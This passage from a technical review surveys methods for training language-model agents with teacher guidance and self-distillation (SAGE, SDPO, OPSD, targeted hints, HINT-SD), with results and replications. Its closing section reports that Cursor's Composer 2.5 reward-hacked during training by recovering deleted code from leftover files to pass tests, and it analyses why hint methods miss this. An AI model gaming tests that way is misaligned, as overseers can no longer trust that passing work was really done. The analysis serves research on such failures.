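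But GRPO can learn all these tasks by itself. The untrained seven-billion-parameter student completed only one of 384 WebShop evaluation episodes, yet GRPO alone raised its success rate to 61.2%. With GATS, the student learned faster and was still ahead after 150 updates. The experiments don't show whether GRPO would have caught up with more training, or whether GATS would help on a task that the small model also fails at. They also cover only models of up to 14 billion parameters and tasks of up to 50 turns, well short of the software repairs that take more than 80 turns.

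### SAGE: asking for help when uncertain

A teacher that has never trained on the task can sometimes be enough if the agent also learns from the environment. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, September 2026) presents SAGE, which uses a general vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) to teach a small neural network to play simple visual games. The network is not a language model, but it faces the same problem of almost never receiving a reward.

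SAGE consults the teacher only when the agent is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, scaled so that 0 means complete confidence and 1 means that every action is equally likely:

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log |\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions in situation $s$. In most of the games, the agent asks for help when this exceeds 0.75. With four actions at probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.68 and the agent chooses for itself. At 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 it is 0.92, so the teacher chooses.

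The environment then carries out the teacher's action, whereas a GATS teacher only scores what the student did. The agent learns from its own actions by reinforcement learning and from the teacher's by imitation, and it needs both. When Bonetta and colleagues removed the imitation, the agent earned almost no reward even with a perfect teacher, although the teacher's actions had led it to successes during training.

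The perfect teacher was a program that followed rules for choosing the right move. With its help, the agent learned three games on which the unguided agent still scored near zero after five million steps, 50 times as many as in the main experiments. In the grid game FrozenLake, the guided agent scored 0.997 out of 1 and the unguided one 0.003. In CardMaze, a card-matching game, the scores were 1.000 and 0.007. In EZPoints, where the agent builds a formula equal to 12 from two cards, the guided agent scored the maximum of 10 and the unguided one 0. Guidance did more than speed up learning on these games, since the unguided agent failed to learn them even with the extra steps.

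Imperfect teachers had mixed results. The next table shows scores after 100,000 training steps with two 27-billion-parameter teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3. The agents played without a teacher when they were scored. The last three games involve finding objects or doors and avoiding lava on a grid.

| Game | Unguided agent | Qwen playing | Agent taught by Qwen | Gemma playing | Agent taught by Gemma |
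|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EZPoints | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | −3.40 | 10.00 |
| CardMaze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Fetch | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| GoToDoor | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| LavaGap | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model can teach a task well even if it performs the task badly. CardMaze gives a reward only after five correct choices in a row, so a teacher can be right fairly often and still earn no reward. Its good advice leads the agent to an occasional reward, which the agent then learns from through reinforcement learning. GATS's rule would have rejected Qwen as a CardMaze teacher because Qwen's success rate was zero, so it had no lead to measure.

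Bad advice does damage, though. In LavaGap, the agent learned the game without guidance and scored 0.95, but with Qwen's guidance it scored 0.69, even though it consulted Qwen on only 2% of steps. With guidance from Gemma or from a teacher that chose at random, it scored zero. Bonetta and colleagues note that imitating a wrong move makes the agent more confident in it, and so less likely to ask again. SAGE withdraws its teacher as the agent becomes more confident, whether or not the agent is right, while GATS bases the withdrawal on measured success. The researchers tried to limit the harm by giving more weight to teacher actions that led to better outcomes than expected, but this didn't consistently help.

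Each of these scores is an average of the best results from three training runs, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. The only test close to the tasks of language-model agents was a visual version of ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded 15% of the time with guidance and 11% without it. The guided agent consulted the teacher on about 27% of its training steps.

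## SDPO: a model that teaches itself from feedback

Self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO, uses the student as its own teacher by giving it more information in its context, whereas a GATS teacher is a second model already trained on the task. The model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct answer to the same question. With the feedback in its context, it then recalculates the probability of each token in its answer, and training moves it towards these new probabilities. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in January in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* and reported faster learning than with GRPO. In October, a replication found that the gains in coding disappeared on problems the model had not trained on.

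### Rescoring an answer

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that includes n and is given feedback to leave n out. When the model rescores its answer with this feedback in the prompt, most probabilities barely change. The large changes are in the part of the code that sets the end of the range, where the mistake is.

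The loss adds up the disagreement at every token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $f$ the feedback. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The symbol sg means that the update treats the informed probabilities as a fixed target. Minimising this loss has the same effect as giving each possible next token $v$ the same kind of advantage as in GATS, with the informed model as the teacher:

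$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student gave the plus sign in "n + 1" a probability of 0.6, and the informed teacher gives it 0.06. The plus sign's advantage is $\ln(0.06/0.6) \approx -2.30$, so the update makes it less likely. A closing bracket would have ended the range correctly, and if its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, its advantage is +1.10. SDPO therefore also learns from tokens the model could have written but didn't. In practice, it scores about the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

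SDPO can learn from a group in which every attempt failed, as long as the environment returns an error message. If the environment returns only a score, SDPO has to use a successful attempt from the same group as feedback, so an all-fail group again provides no training signal. SDPO also takes less time than retrying the task, which is what FC-SWE does, because rescoring existing text is much faster than writing a new answer.

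The teacher changes as the student does, which can make training unstable. When the two changed at the same rate, accuracy on a coding test peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 49.3% when the teacher's weights followed a slow-moving average of the student's.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) within days of SDPO. The OPSD teacher reads a reference solution from the dataset instead of feedback on the attempt, and its weights stay frozen. OPSD matched GRPO on competition maths while generating far fewer tokens, because it needed only one answer per problem, of up to 1,024 tokens. GRPO's answers could run to about 16,000 tokens.

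### The original results

Hübotter and colleagues mainly tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, scored 27.9% before training, 48.8% after training with SDPO, and 41.2% after training with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool calls, where the feedback was a successful attempt from the same group, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%.

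Part of SDPO's coding gain came from the feedback itself rather than from scoring each token. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into a single number for each answer, SDPO still beat GRPO. After 60 updates, the model reached 39.9% when the teacher received only the program's output, 42.6% when it received only a successful attempt, and 48.3% when it received both. Adding the failed answer to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%. FC-SWE's agent also did slightly better without its failed patch.

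SDPO depends on a model's ability to use information in its context. It performed only slightly better than GRPO on small Qwen3 models, and worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model got it right in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues regard this as more efficient reasoning, although later work suggests that shorter answers can have drawbacks.

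### The replication on unseen problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 coding problems, using a random half of each problem's tests, then evaluated the model on the same problems with the full set of tests. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), at MIT and the MIT-IBM research lab, split the problems into two equal sets and trained on only one. They ran each method four times on each of three models, for 200 updates. The table shows the change in percentage points from the untrained model.

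| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's solutions to the training problems usually passed tests that the model had never seen, so the model had learned to solve those problems, not just to pass particular tests. But it had not become better at programming in general. There were about 65 unseen problems, each worth 1.5 points, so the gap between the two methods was only three to eight problems, but GRPO was ahead on all three models.

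The original comparison also ended at a point that favoured SDPO. On the training problems, SDPO was ahead after 80 updates, about where that comparison ended. GRPO overtook it after about 160 updates on both Qwen3 models, but not on Olmo.

Adhinarta and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on the others.

| Training subject | Score on that subject, SDPO | Score on that subject, GRPO | Average change on other subjects, SDPO | Average change on other subjects, GRPO |
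|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool calls | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on the subject they trained on, averaging 66.1% and 67.0%. But after training on any of the sciences, SDPO's average score on the other subjects fell by 7 to 17 points, although some individual scores rose. The physics-trained model's score on tool calls fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, with wide variation between runs.

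These results conflict with one of the original findings. Hübotter and colleagues tested their coding models on instruction following, writing and general knowledge, and found that those trained with SDPO lost less of their earlier ability than those trained with GRPO. The difference was only 0.6 points, and the training and test subjects were different, so neither result rules out the other.

### Whether OPSD's teacher uses the solution

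Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before the answer. Zhao and colleagues used a teacher in thinking mode to score answers that the student wrote with thinking off. The teacher had two advantages over the student, access to the solution and thinking mode, and Adhinarta and colleagues tested them separately. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's average score on three maths competitions with thinking off. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

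| What the teacher saw | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| A different problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Nearly all the improvement depended on the teacher's thinking mode. Removing the solution from the teacher's prompt barely changed the probabilities it gave each token in a sample answer. The students had learned to think at length even with thinking mode off. Many wrote the marker that closes a thinking passage, though none was open.

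Other audits reached similar conclusions. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that teachers without the solution often did as well as teachers with it, or better. They also found a possible reason, which is that a model can solve a problem with the solution in view and still be bad at finding someone else's mistakes. On problems that their models had repeatedly failed, the solution raised the teacher's own success rate from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. But when asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, the teacher with the solution noticed only 13% to 25.5% of errors.

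Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the solution added little. They wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 maths problems, from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace. Training with no reference improved a small Qwen model by 1.8 points. A polished solution added another 1.3, but this extra gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In a second model family, the complete trace added two points midway through training, but by the end every version scored below the untrained model.

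### Comparing the directions of the updates

Adhinarta and colleagues also asked whether a self-distillation update points in a useful direction. If $J$ is the expected reward on unseen problems, a small step of size $\eta$ in direction $g$ changes it by approximately

$$J(\theta+\eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla J(\theta),\, g\rangle$$

The reward therefore rises if the update points broadly the same way as $\nabla J$, the direction of steepest improvement. The researchers estimated that direction by running GRPO on the unseen problems and measured the cosine similarity between it and each method's update. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

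On the coding problems, GRPO's updates had similarities to the useful direction of 0.121, 0.070 and 0.422 on the three models, while SDPO's had −0.167, 0.013 and 0.062. In maths, the updates from all 24 versions of OPSD tested on Qwen3 models pointed away from the useful direction. The self-distillation updates were also nearly identical from run to run, while GRPO's varied a great deal. A teacher that scores every token provides a much less noisy signal, but here that signal consistently pointed in an unhelpful direction.

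This test took its reference direction from GRPO, which may favour GRPO's own updates, and it measured only the first step of training. The updates from OPSD with a thinking teacher also pointed the wrong way, yet OPSD greatly improved the student's scores with thinking off. The comparison is therefore more useful as a possible explanation of SDPO's failure on unseen problems than as separate proof of it.

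### Leakage of privileged information

A student can also learn to behave as if it had the teacher's information. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OPSD-trained model that calculates an answer to a statistics question, then objects that "the reference solution says" something else, though its prompt contains no such solution. Such mentions became more common throughout 100 updates, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then fell.

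Yang and colleagues call this leakage and trace it to the loss. Many problems have several good solutions, and the student can't tell which one the teacher has read. Suppose the teacher gives the word "factor" a probability of 0.9 after reading one solution and 0.1 after reading another. If both are equally common, the best an uninformed student can do is 0.5. Its loss is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$, whichever solution the teacher read. In general,

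$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^{*} + I(Y_t; R\mid X, Y_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{*}$ is the part that the student can reduce by learning the teacher's average behaviour. The term $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the next token $Y_t$ depends on the privileged information $R$ once the problem $X$ and the text so far are known.

The second term doesn't pull the student in any direction on average, but each update pulls it towards one particular solution. Yang and colleagues argue that these pulls accumulate until the model has memorised which solution belongs to which problem. This would help on training problems but not on new ones, as the replication found with SDPO. The explanation fits the results, but nobody has measured how much of SDPO's loss it accounts for.

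### Losing the habit of self-correction

An informed teacher has little need to hesitate, and its student can learn to stop hesitating too. Kim and colleagues had already found this when they fine-tuned a model on answers it wrote with the solution in view. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same thing happens when the teacher only scores text the student wrote.

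All five models they trained in thinking mode got worse on competition maths. The largest relative drop was 17%, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose average fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. The same model improved to 39.2% when a larger teacher without the solution scored its answers. When that larger teacher had the solution, the student fell to 35.0%. This comparison is good evidence that the teacher's access to the solution caused the harm, because the student, the larger teacher and the length of training stayed the same.

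The scores of individual tokens suggest how. In one correct answer, the informed teacher gave "but" an advantage of −12.7 and also penalised "Maybe". After training with an informed teacher, the student used "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. The trained models did as well as before, or better, when they had only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to answer in. They did worse than before when they had 32,000 or more, presumably because they no longer used the extra tokens to check their work.

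It is less certain that suppressing these words lowers the scores. Zhang and colleagues found the same penalty on such words whether the training helped or did harm. When they relaxed the loss on those words, the student used them about as often as before.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, trained models to move away from the informed teacher. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.5% to 73.8%, and its answers became almost four times as long. The model did nearly as well when the teacher had read the solution to a different problem. But Qwen3-8B scores about 76% with thinking mode on, so the training mostly recovered an ability the model already had.

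He and colleagues also report that ordinary OPSD moves a student away from its teacher, because the method caps each token's contribution to the loss. They set the cap at one ten-millionth, while Zhang and colleagues, and Qiu and Agarwal, used 0.05. A cap that low removes nearly all the pull towards tokens the teacher prefers, so the finding may not apply to OPSD with the usual cap.

### Which information helps

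*One Symptom, Three Levers*, the August review, proposes that privileged information is safe when the student could work it out itself at test time. It describes two comparisons that partly support this. In one, a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones beat the full reference solution by 5.3 points. In the other, a stronger model taught a weaker one, and step-by-step hints raised a score from 63.0% to 71.3%, while the answer alone lowered it to 59.5%.

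The review ranks bare answers as the riskiest kind of information, but Kaur and colleagues found that they did less damage than full solutions. A bare answer may give the teacher too little information to change its scores much.

SDPO's use of successful attempts can also make the model's solutions less varied. An attempt picked at random usually takes the model's most common approach, so training makes that approach even more common. The review cites an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's score on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its score over 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Adhinarta and colleagues likewise found that SDPO models wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem.

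### Proposed repairs

Yang and colleagues' repair, RLSD, lets the reward decide whether a token becomes more or less likely and uses the teacher only to decide by how much. *CEPO* (2026), which builds on this method, writes the adjusted advantage as

$$\hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}$$

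Here $A$ is the GRPO advantage, $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the teacher's influence. In a failed attempt, a token whose probability falls from 0.6 under the student to 0.06 under the teacher has $w_t = 10$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 1, clipping reduces this to 1.2, so the token's penalty grows by a fifth. In tests on questions about images, RLSD scored higher after 200 updates than GRPO did after 400. But when every attempt fails, $A$ and $\hat A_t$ are both zero, so RLSD loses SDPO's main benefit for long tasks, which is that it can learn even when no attempt succeeds.

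*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the teacher's signal but weakens it where teacher and student disagree most, on the theory that large disagreements come from the privileged information. Its target is proportional to $\pi_T^{1-\alpha}\pi_S^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ grows with the disagreement. On science questions, DemoPSD beat SDPO and GRPO by up to 4.2%, and it kept its accuracy on a separate science test where SDPO declined. But the rule can't distinguish leakage from a real mistake, and in the counting example the largest disagreement came exactly where the student was wrong.

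Purified OPSD estimates the leakage directly by giving a teacher the solution without the problem. It treats whatever that teacher favours as a shortcut and discounts it. Other methods limit what the teacher is given. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) varies how much of the solution the teacher gets, and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the solution with a short outline chosen based on whether it led to correct answers.

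### The best case for self-distillation

The strongest evidence for SDPO comes from a use where the aim is to memorise the training problem. Hübotter and colleagues took nine programming problems so hard that 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of containing a success. They trained the model on one problem at a time, using only the error messages from its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept past feedback in the context. GRPO could not have started learning before the first success. The set was small and included only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved, but the result shows that feedback can lead a model to a first success that sampling alone would probably miss.

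There is also evidence that students can learn something from a solution that helps them on new problems. Qiu and Agarwal trained students in thinking mode with teachers in the same mode, so a teacher without the solution would have matched the student exactly and taught it nothing. Purified OPSD ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, while standard OPSD ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. They take this as proof that supervision based on a solution can improve accuracy on new problems, though standard OPSD does not do so reliably.

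The replication trained on only about 65 coding problems, which encourages memorising, though GRPO still improved on new problems after training on the same set. Adhinarta and colleagues deliberately left out methods such as RLSD that combine the teacher with an ordinary reward, so their results are not evidence against those methods.

### Single answers and agents

All these experiments concern single answers: a maths solution, a short program, a multiple-choice answer or one tool call. Hübotter and colleagues left agents to future work. In a long task, the feedback often describes only the final state, but the teacher has to use it to rescore dozens of earlier decisions. In the dask repair, a teacher that had read the failing test could rightly give the new block size a lower score. But it might also favour opening the right file without searching for it first, which is the same problem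 that hints can cause.

Researchers have begun to adapt the method. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) turns the outcome of an attempt into a short diagnosis, which the teacher reads before rescoring the agent's original actions. *PR-OPD* (2026) lists several methods in which the teacher is the agent itself, given a written skill that it won't have when deployed.

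The agent results so far are more encouraging than those in maths, but they come from different methods. RetireOPD's informed teacher, for example, had already practised the task, and its student also learned from the reward. Nobody has repeated the replication's test with agents, which would mean comparing SDPO with GRPO on tasks the agent had never seen. Kaur and colleagues suggest that training agents this way may require limits on how much the teacher sees and where its scores apply. They cite the short hints that Cursor used to correct single steps in Composer 2.5.

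## Composer 2.5: correcting one step of a long run

SDPO's teacher reads feedback on a whole answer and rescores every token. A coding agent's attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of which need no correction. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, the coding agent it released in May 2026, it put a hint at the turn that had gone wrong and used the hint to correct only that turn. The end-of-task reward still applied to the whole attempt. Companies rarely publish how they guide a commercial model during training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* is brief, but later research, some of it from Cursor, tests similar methods in more detail.

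### A hint at the faulty turn

In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives a "Tool not found" error, and switches to a valid tool. One error among hundreds of calls hardly changes the final reward. If the finished patch passes the tests, GRPO even reinforces the bad call.

After the attempt, the trainer inserts a hint into the context of the faulty turn. In this example, the hint would begin "Reminder: Available tools…" and list the tools. The same model, now serving as the teacher, then rescores the turn with the hint in its context. Suppose the agent gave the missing tool a probability of 0.60 and a suitable real one 0.30, and the hint changes these to 0.02 and 0.85. The missing tool gets an advantage of $\ln(0.02/0.60) \approx -3.40$ and the real one $\ln(0.85/0.30) \approx +1.04$. The update moves the agent towards the hinted probabilities on that turn only.

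An agent normally has its list of tools in context, so this hint only draws attention to something the agent could have checked. That makes it less risky than a hint naming the file that contains a bug. Cursor also used hints to improve coding style and communication, which the agent can likewise improve without hidden information.

Cursor's announcement doesn't compare training with and without the hints. Composer 2.5 started from the same model as Composer 2, but Cursor also gave it harder problems and 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so the improvement between the two versions can't be credited to the hints. Cursor's announcement of its next model, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, doesn't mention textual feedback.

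### Cursor's later comparison

A controlled test came in November, on a different model. Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called targeted guidance and confirm that Cursor used a version of it for Composer 2.5. Their own experiments trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller open-weight model, on software tasks. The loss is

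$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \sum_{t\in\mathcal{F}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t, f_t)]\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of turns that broke a rule, $s_t$ is the context at turn $t$, $f_t$ is the hint for that turn, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the hints. Each rule has its own fixed hint and its own reward. To choose the wording, the researchers suggest trying out hints on the untrained model and keeping only those that raise its average score.

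In the first experiment, the researchers added a setting to the agent's search tool that controls how many lines it returns. The untrained model never used the setting, even with an example in the prompt, so a reward for using it had nothing to reinforce. With a hint at each incorrect call, the model learned the new format, and its coding performance did not get worse.

The second experiment set seven rules for the agent's final message, such as including a Markdown table. The table below gives the average over all seven rules and the results for three rules that the model never followed when trained on the coding reward alone.

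| Training | Average, seven rules | Markdown | Approval | Commands run | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding reward only | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Rewards for the rules, no hints | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Hints, no rewards for the rules | 51% | 77% | 25% | 1% | 30% |
| Hints and rewards for the rules | 80% | 85% | 55% | 64% | 33% |

Rewards alone improved compliance with the rules that the model already sometimes followed, but compliance with these three stayed at zero. This is a small example of the discovery problem. Hints led the model to its first success on most rules, and the rewards then made the new behaviour more reliable.

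The agent solved the same share of coding tasks with the full method as with the coding reward alone. Frans and colleagues were not trying to raise that share, so their results show that an agent can learn new habits without becoming a worse programmer, but not that hints help it solve harder problems. The margins they report measure variation between the last 32 training steps, so they are a poor guide to how much a second training run would differ.

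The agent had to include a status report written as a poem on every turn. It never wrote one under ordinary GRPO, but it did with targeted guidance. Giving the hint on every turn, including turns that already had a poem, lowered the share of coding tasks the agent solved. Constant hints also did harm in Guide's maths experiments.

A high value of $\lambda$ improved style quickly at first, but then the model's choices became much more random, its output grew longer and training collapsed. The teacher and student share weights, so a student that becomes more random may make its teacher more random too. When the loss covered the model's private reasoning before its final message, the model began to write itself reminders about formatting, and the scores rose steadily. Otherwise, the model kept gaining one style rule and losing another.

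### How HINT-SD finds the turn to correct

A call to a missing tool produces an error at once, and a formatting rule is easy to check. Other mistakes show up only later. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to book a flight. The agent finds a fare of $300 where it expected $850, asks the customer to confirm, and never makes the booking. When the customer then asks for travel insurance, the agent tries to buy it with an invented booking number. The error message, "Booking not found", appears one turn after the omission that caused it.

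In HINT-SD, the model reads the complete failed attempt to find the cause. It lists up to three faulty turns, with a one- or two-sentence correction for each. For the flight, the corrections were to make the booking, not to use an invented number, and to ask for the invoice only once a booking existed. As in Composer 2.5, the model with the correction in its context then acts as the teacher for that turn. But HINT-SD's loss has no reward term, so the end-of-task score only identifies which attempts failed.

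Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, on AppWorld's simulated apps and on BFCL v3, a benchmark of conversations in which the agent must call the right functions. Each score is the average over four attempts per task, all made without feedback.

| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 28.4% | 6.8% |
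| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| SDPO, one piece of feedback for the whole attempt | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenClaw-RL, feedback at every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| HINT-SD, first faulty turn only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| HINT-SD, up to three faulty turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

On BFCL v3, the full version of HINT-SD scored 13.6 points higher than feedback at every turn, and on AppWorld it scored 10.8 points higher. It was also 2.26 times as fast, taking 37 seconds per training step instead of 85, because it generated feedback and trained on far fewer turns. Scores across repeated runs had standard deviations below one point, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. On BFCL v3, HINT-SD also beat GRPO by seven points with a three-billion-parameter model and by 12 points with a seven-billion-parameter one.

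The GRPO baseline had little to learn from on AppWorld. The untrained model solved only 14% of the test tasks at least once in four attempts, and GRPO used groups of four. If the training tasks were similarly hard, about 86% of groups would have contained no success at the start of training. HINT-SD has the advantage of being able to learn from those failures, but its lead might shrink with a stronger starting model or larger groups.

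The method depends on the model's ability to diagnose its own mistakes. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini check 765 turns that HINT-SD had picked from 631 failed attempts, and it judged 91% of them relevant to the failure. GPT-5.4-mini also chose faulty turns independently. When the mistake was an explicit error, such as an invalid call, the two models picked the same turn 85% of the time. For mistakes in reasoning or in keeping track of earlier results, they agreed only 57% of the time, although their choices were usually within one turn of each other. Being one turn off matters because the method trains only the turn it selects.

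Better diagnosis does raise the score. The trained model reached 48.6% on BFCL v3 and 20.8% on AppWorld when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the feedback, compared with 36.3% and 15.9% when the only feedback was the environment's own messages. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* offers an explanation. In one example, a teacher that saw only the environment's response put most of its correction on a placeholder value from that response. After reading a diagnosis of the whole attempt, it put the correction on the agent's wrong choice of tool. Agents trained this way matched or beat GRPO on three benchmarks with one-eighth as many attempts.

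### Where to put the feedback

To isolate the effect of placement, Yeo and colleagues took failed attempts by the untrained model and gave it the same feedback in one of two places. The model read the feedback either at the start of a fresh attempt or just before the faulty turn, where it resumed the failed attempt. The table shows the gain in success rate over the same kind of attempt without feedback.

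| Benchmark | Feedback at the start | Feedback at the faulty turn |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | +2.7 points | +8.7 points |
| AppWorld | +0.4 points | +2.2 points |

Part of this difference is expected because the feedback describes one particular mistake, and a fresh attempt may never reach the same situation. The experiment also measures how well the model uses feedback while acting, not how much the model learns from it. But a teacher that responds more strongly to a hint gives the student a clearer target, and the training results are consistent with this. SDPO, whose teacher read its feedback at the start and rescored every action, scored well below HINT-SD on both benchmarks.

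The right place to correct the agent also changes during training. Over the first 15 passes through the BFCL v3 tasks, the share of corrections at turn nine or later rose from 14% to 24.5%, as the agent made fewer early mistakes and got further before failing.

*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to software repair. Throughout an attempt, the teacher sees a general reminder drawn from the final test results. It also sees short reminders that each apply to a single turn. When an untrained or partly trained model received these reminders while working, the single-turn ones generally helped more than the general one, and the two together helped most. The agent learns from the teacher only after failed attempts, and learns to imitate its own transcript after successful ones.

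With this training, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 55.8% to 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 41.6% to 47.9% on average over three software benchmarks, without reminders at test time. This is the most direct evidence that such corrections can help an agent complete software tasks. However, Luo and colleagues did not compare OPRD with GRPO, and some of the gain may come from the model imitating its own successes.

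A teacher is of little use if it doesn't act on the hint, so before OPRD began, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of following reminders. This raised the share of reminders it acted on from 49% to 77%. Skipping the fine-tuning lowered the final average by 3.6 points.

### Passing the tests the wrong way

During the same training run, Composer 2.5 also learned to earn rewards in ways Cursor did not intend, which is called reward hacking. To create harder tasks, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, then asked Composer to write it again and checked the result with the program's tests. In some attempts, Composer recovered details of the missing code from leftover files instead of working them out. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools that use agents to inspect the attempts.

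Hints like those described above don't prevent this, because only a failure triggers them. An attempt that passes every test by recovering deleted code looks like a success, so HINT-SD would never examine it, and OPRD would train the agent to imitate it. Targeted guidance would correct it only if someone had already written a rule against the workaround and had a way to detect violations.

Even then, the reward would work against the hint. Suppose three of eight attempts pass, two of them by using leftover files. Under plain GRPO, all three get an advantage of +1.29. If a hint against using those files lowers the probability of the decisive action from 0.5 to 0.05, it contributes $\lambda \ln(0.05/0.5) \approx -2.30\lambda$. If both parts of the loss count the token equally, the hint outweighs the reward only when $\lambda$ is above 0.56. Frans and colleagues found that too high a weight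 makes training collapse. Scoring the two attempts that used leftover files as failures would make the reward and the hint push in the same direction.

Frans and colleagues argue that their method can still converge to the best policy, because the hints stop once the agent follows every rule, leaving only the reward to guide training. For the same reason, a flawed reward determines what the agent finally learns. If the easiest way to pass the tests is a workaround, the agent will still learn to use it, even if its tool calls are perfect and its writing is clear.

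Hindsight feedback is also based on the benchmark's definition of success. In the flight example, the agent asked the customer to confirm because the fare was not what it had expected. Many customers would welcome that question before their card was charged. But the benchmark counted the attempt as a failure, so the feedback was to go ahead and book.

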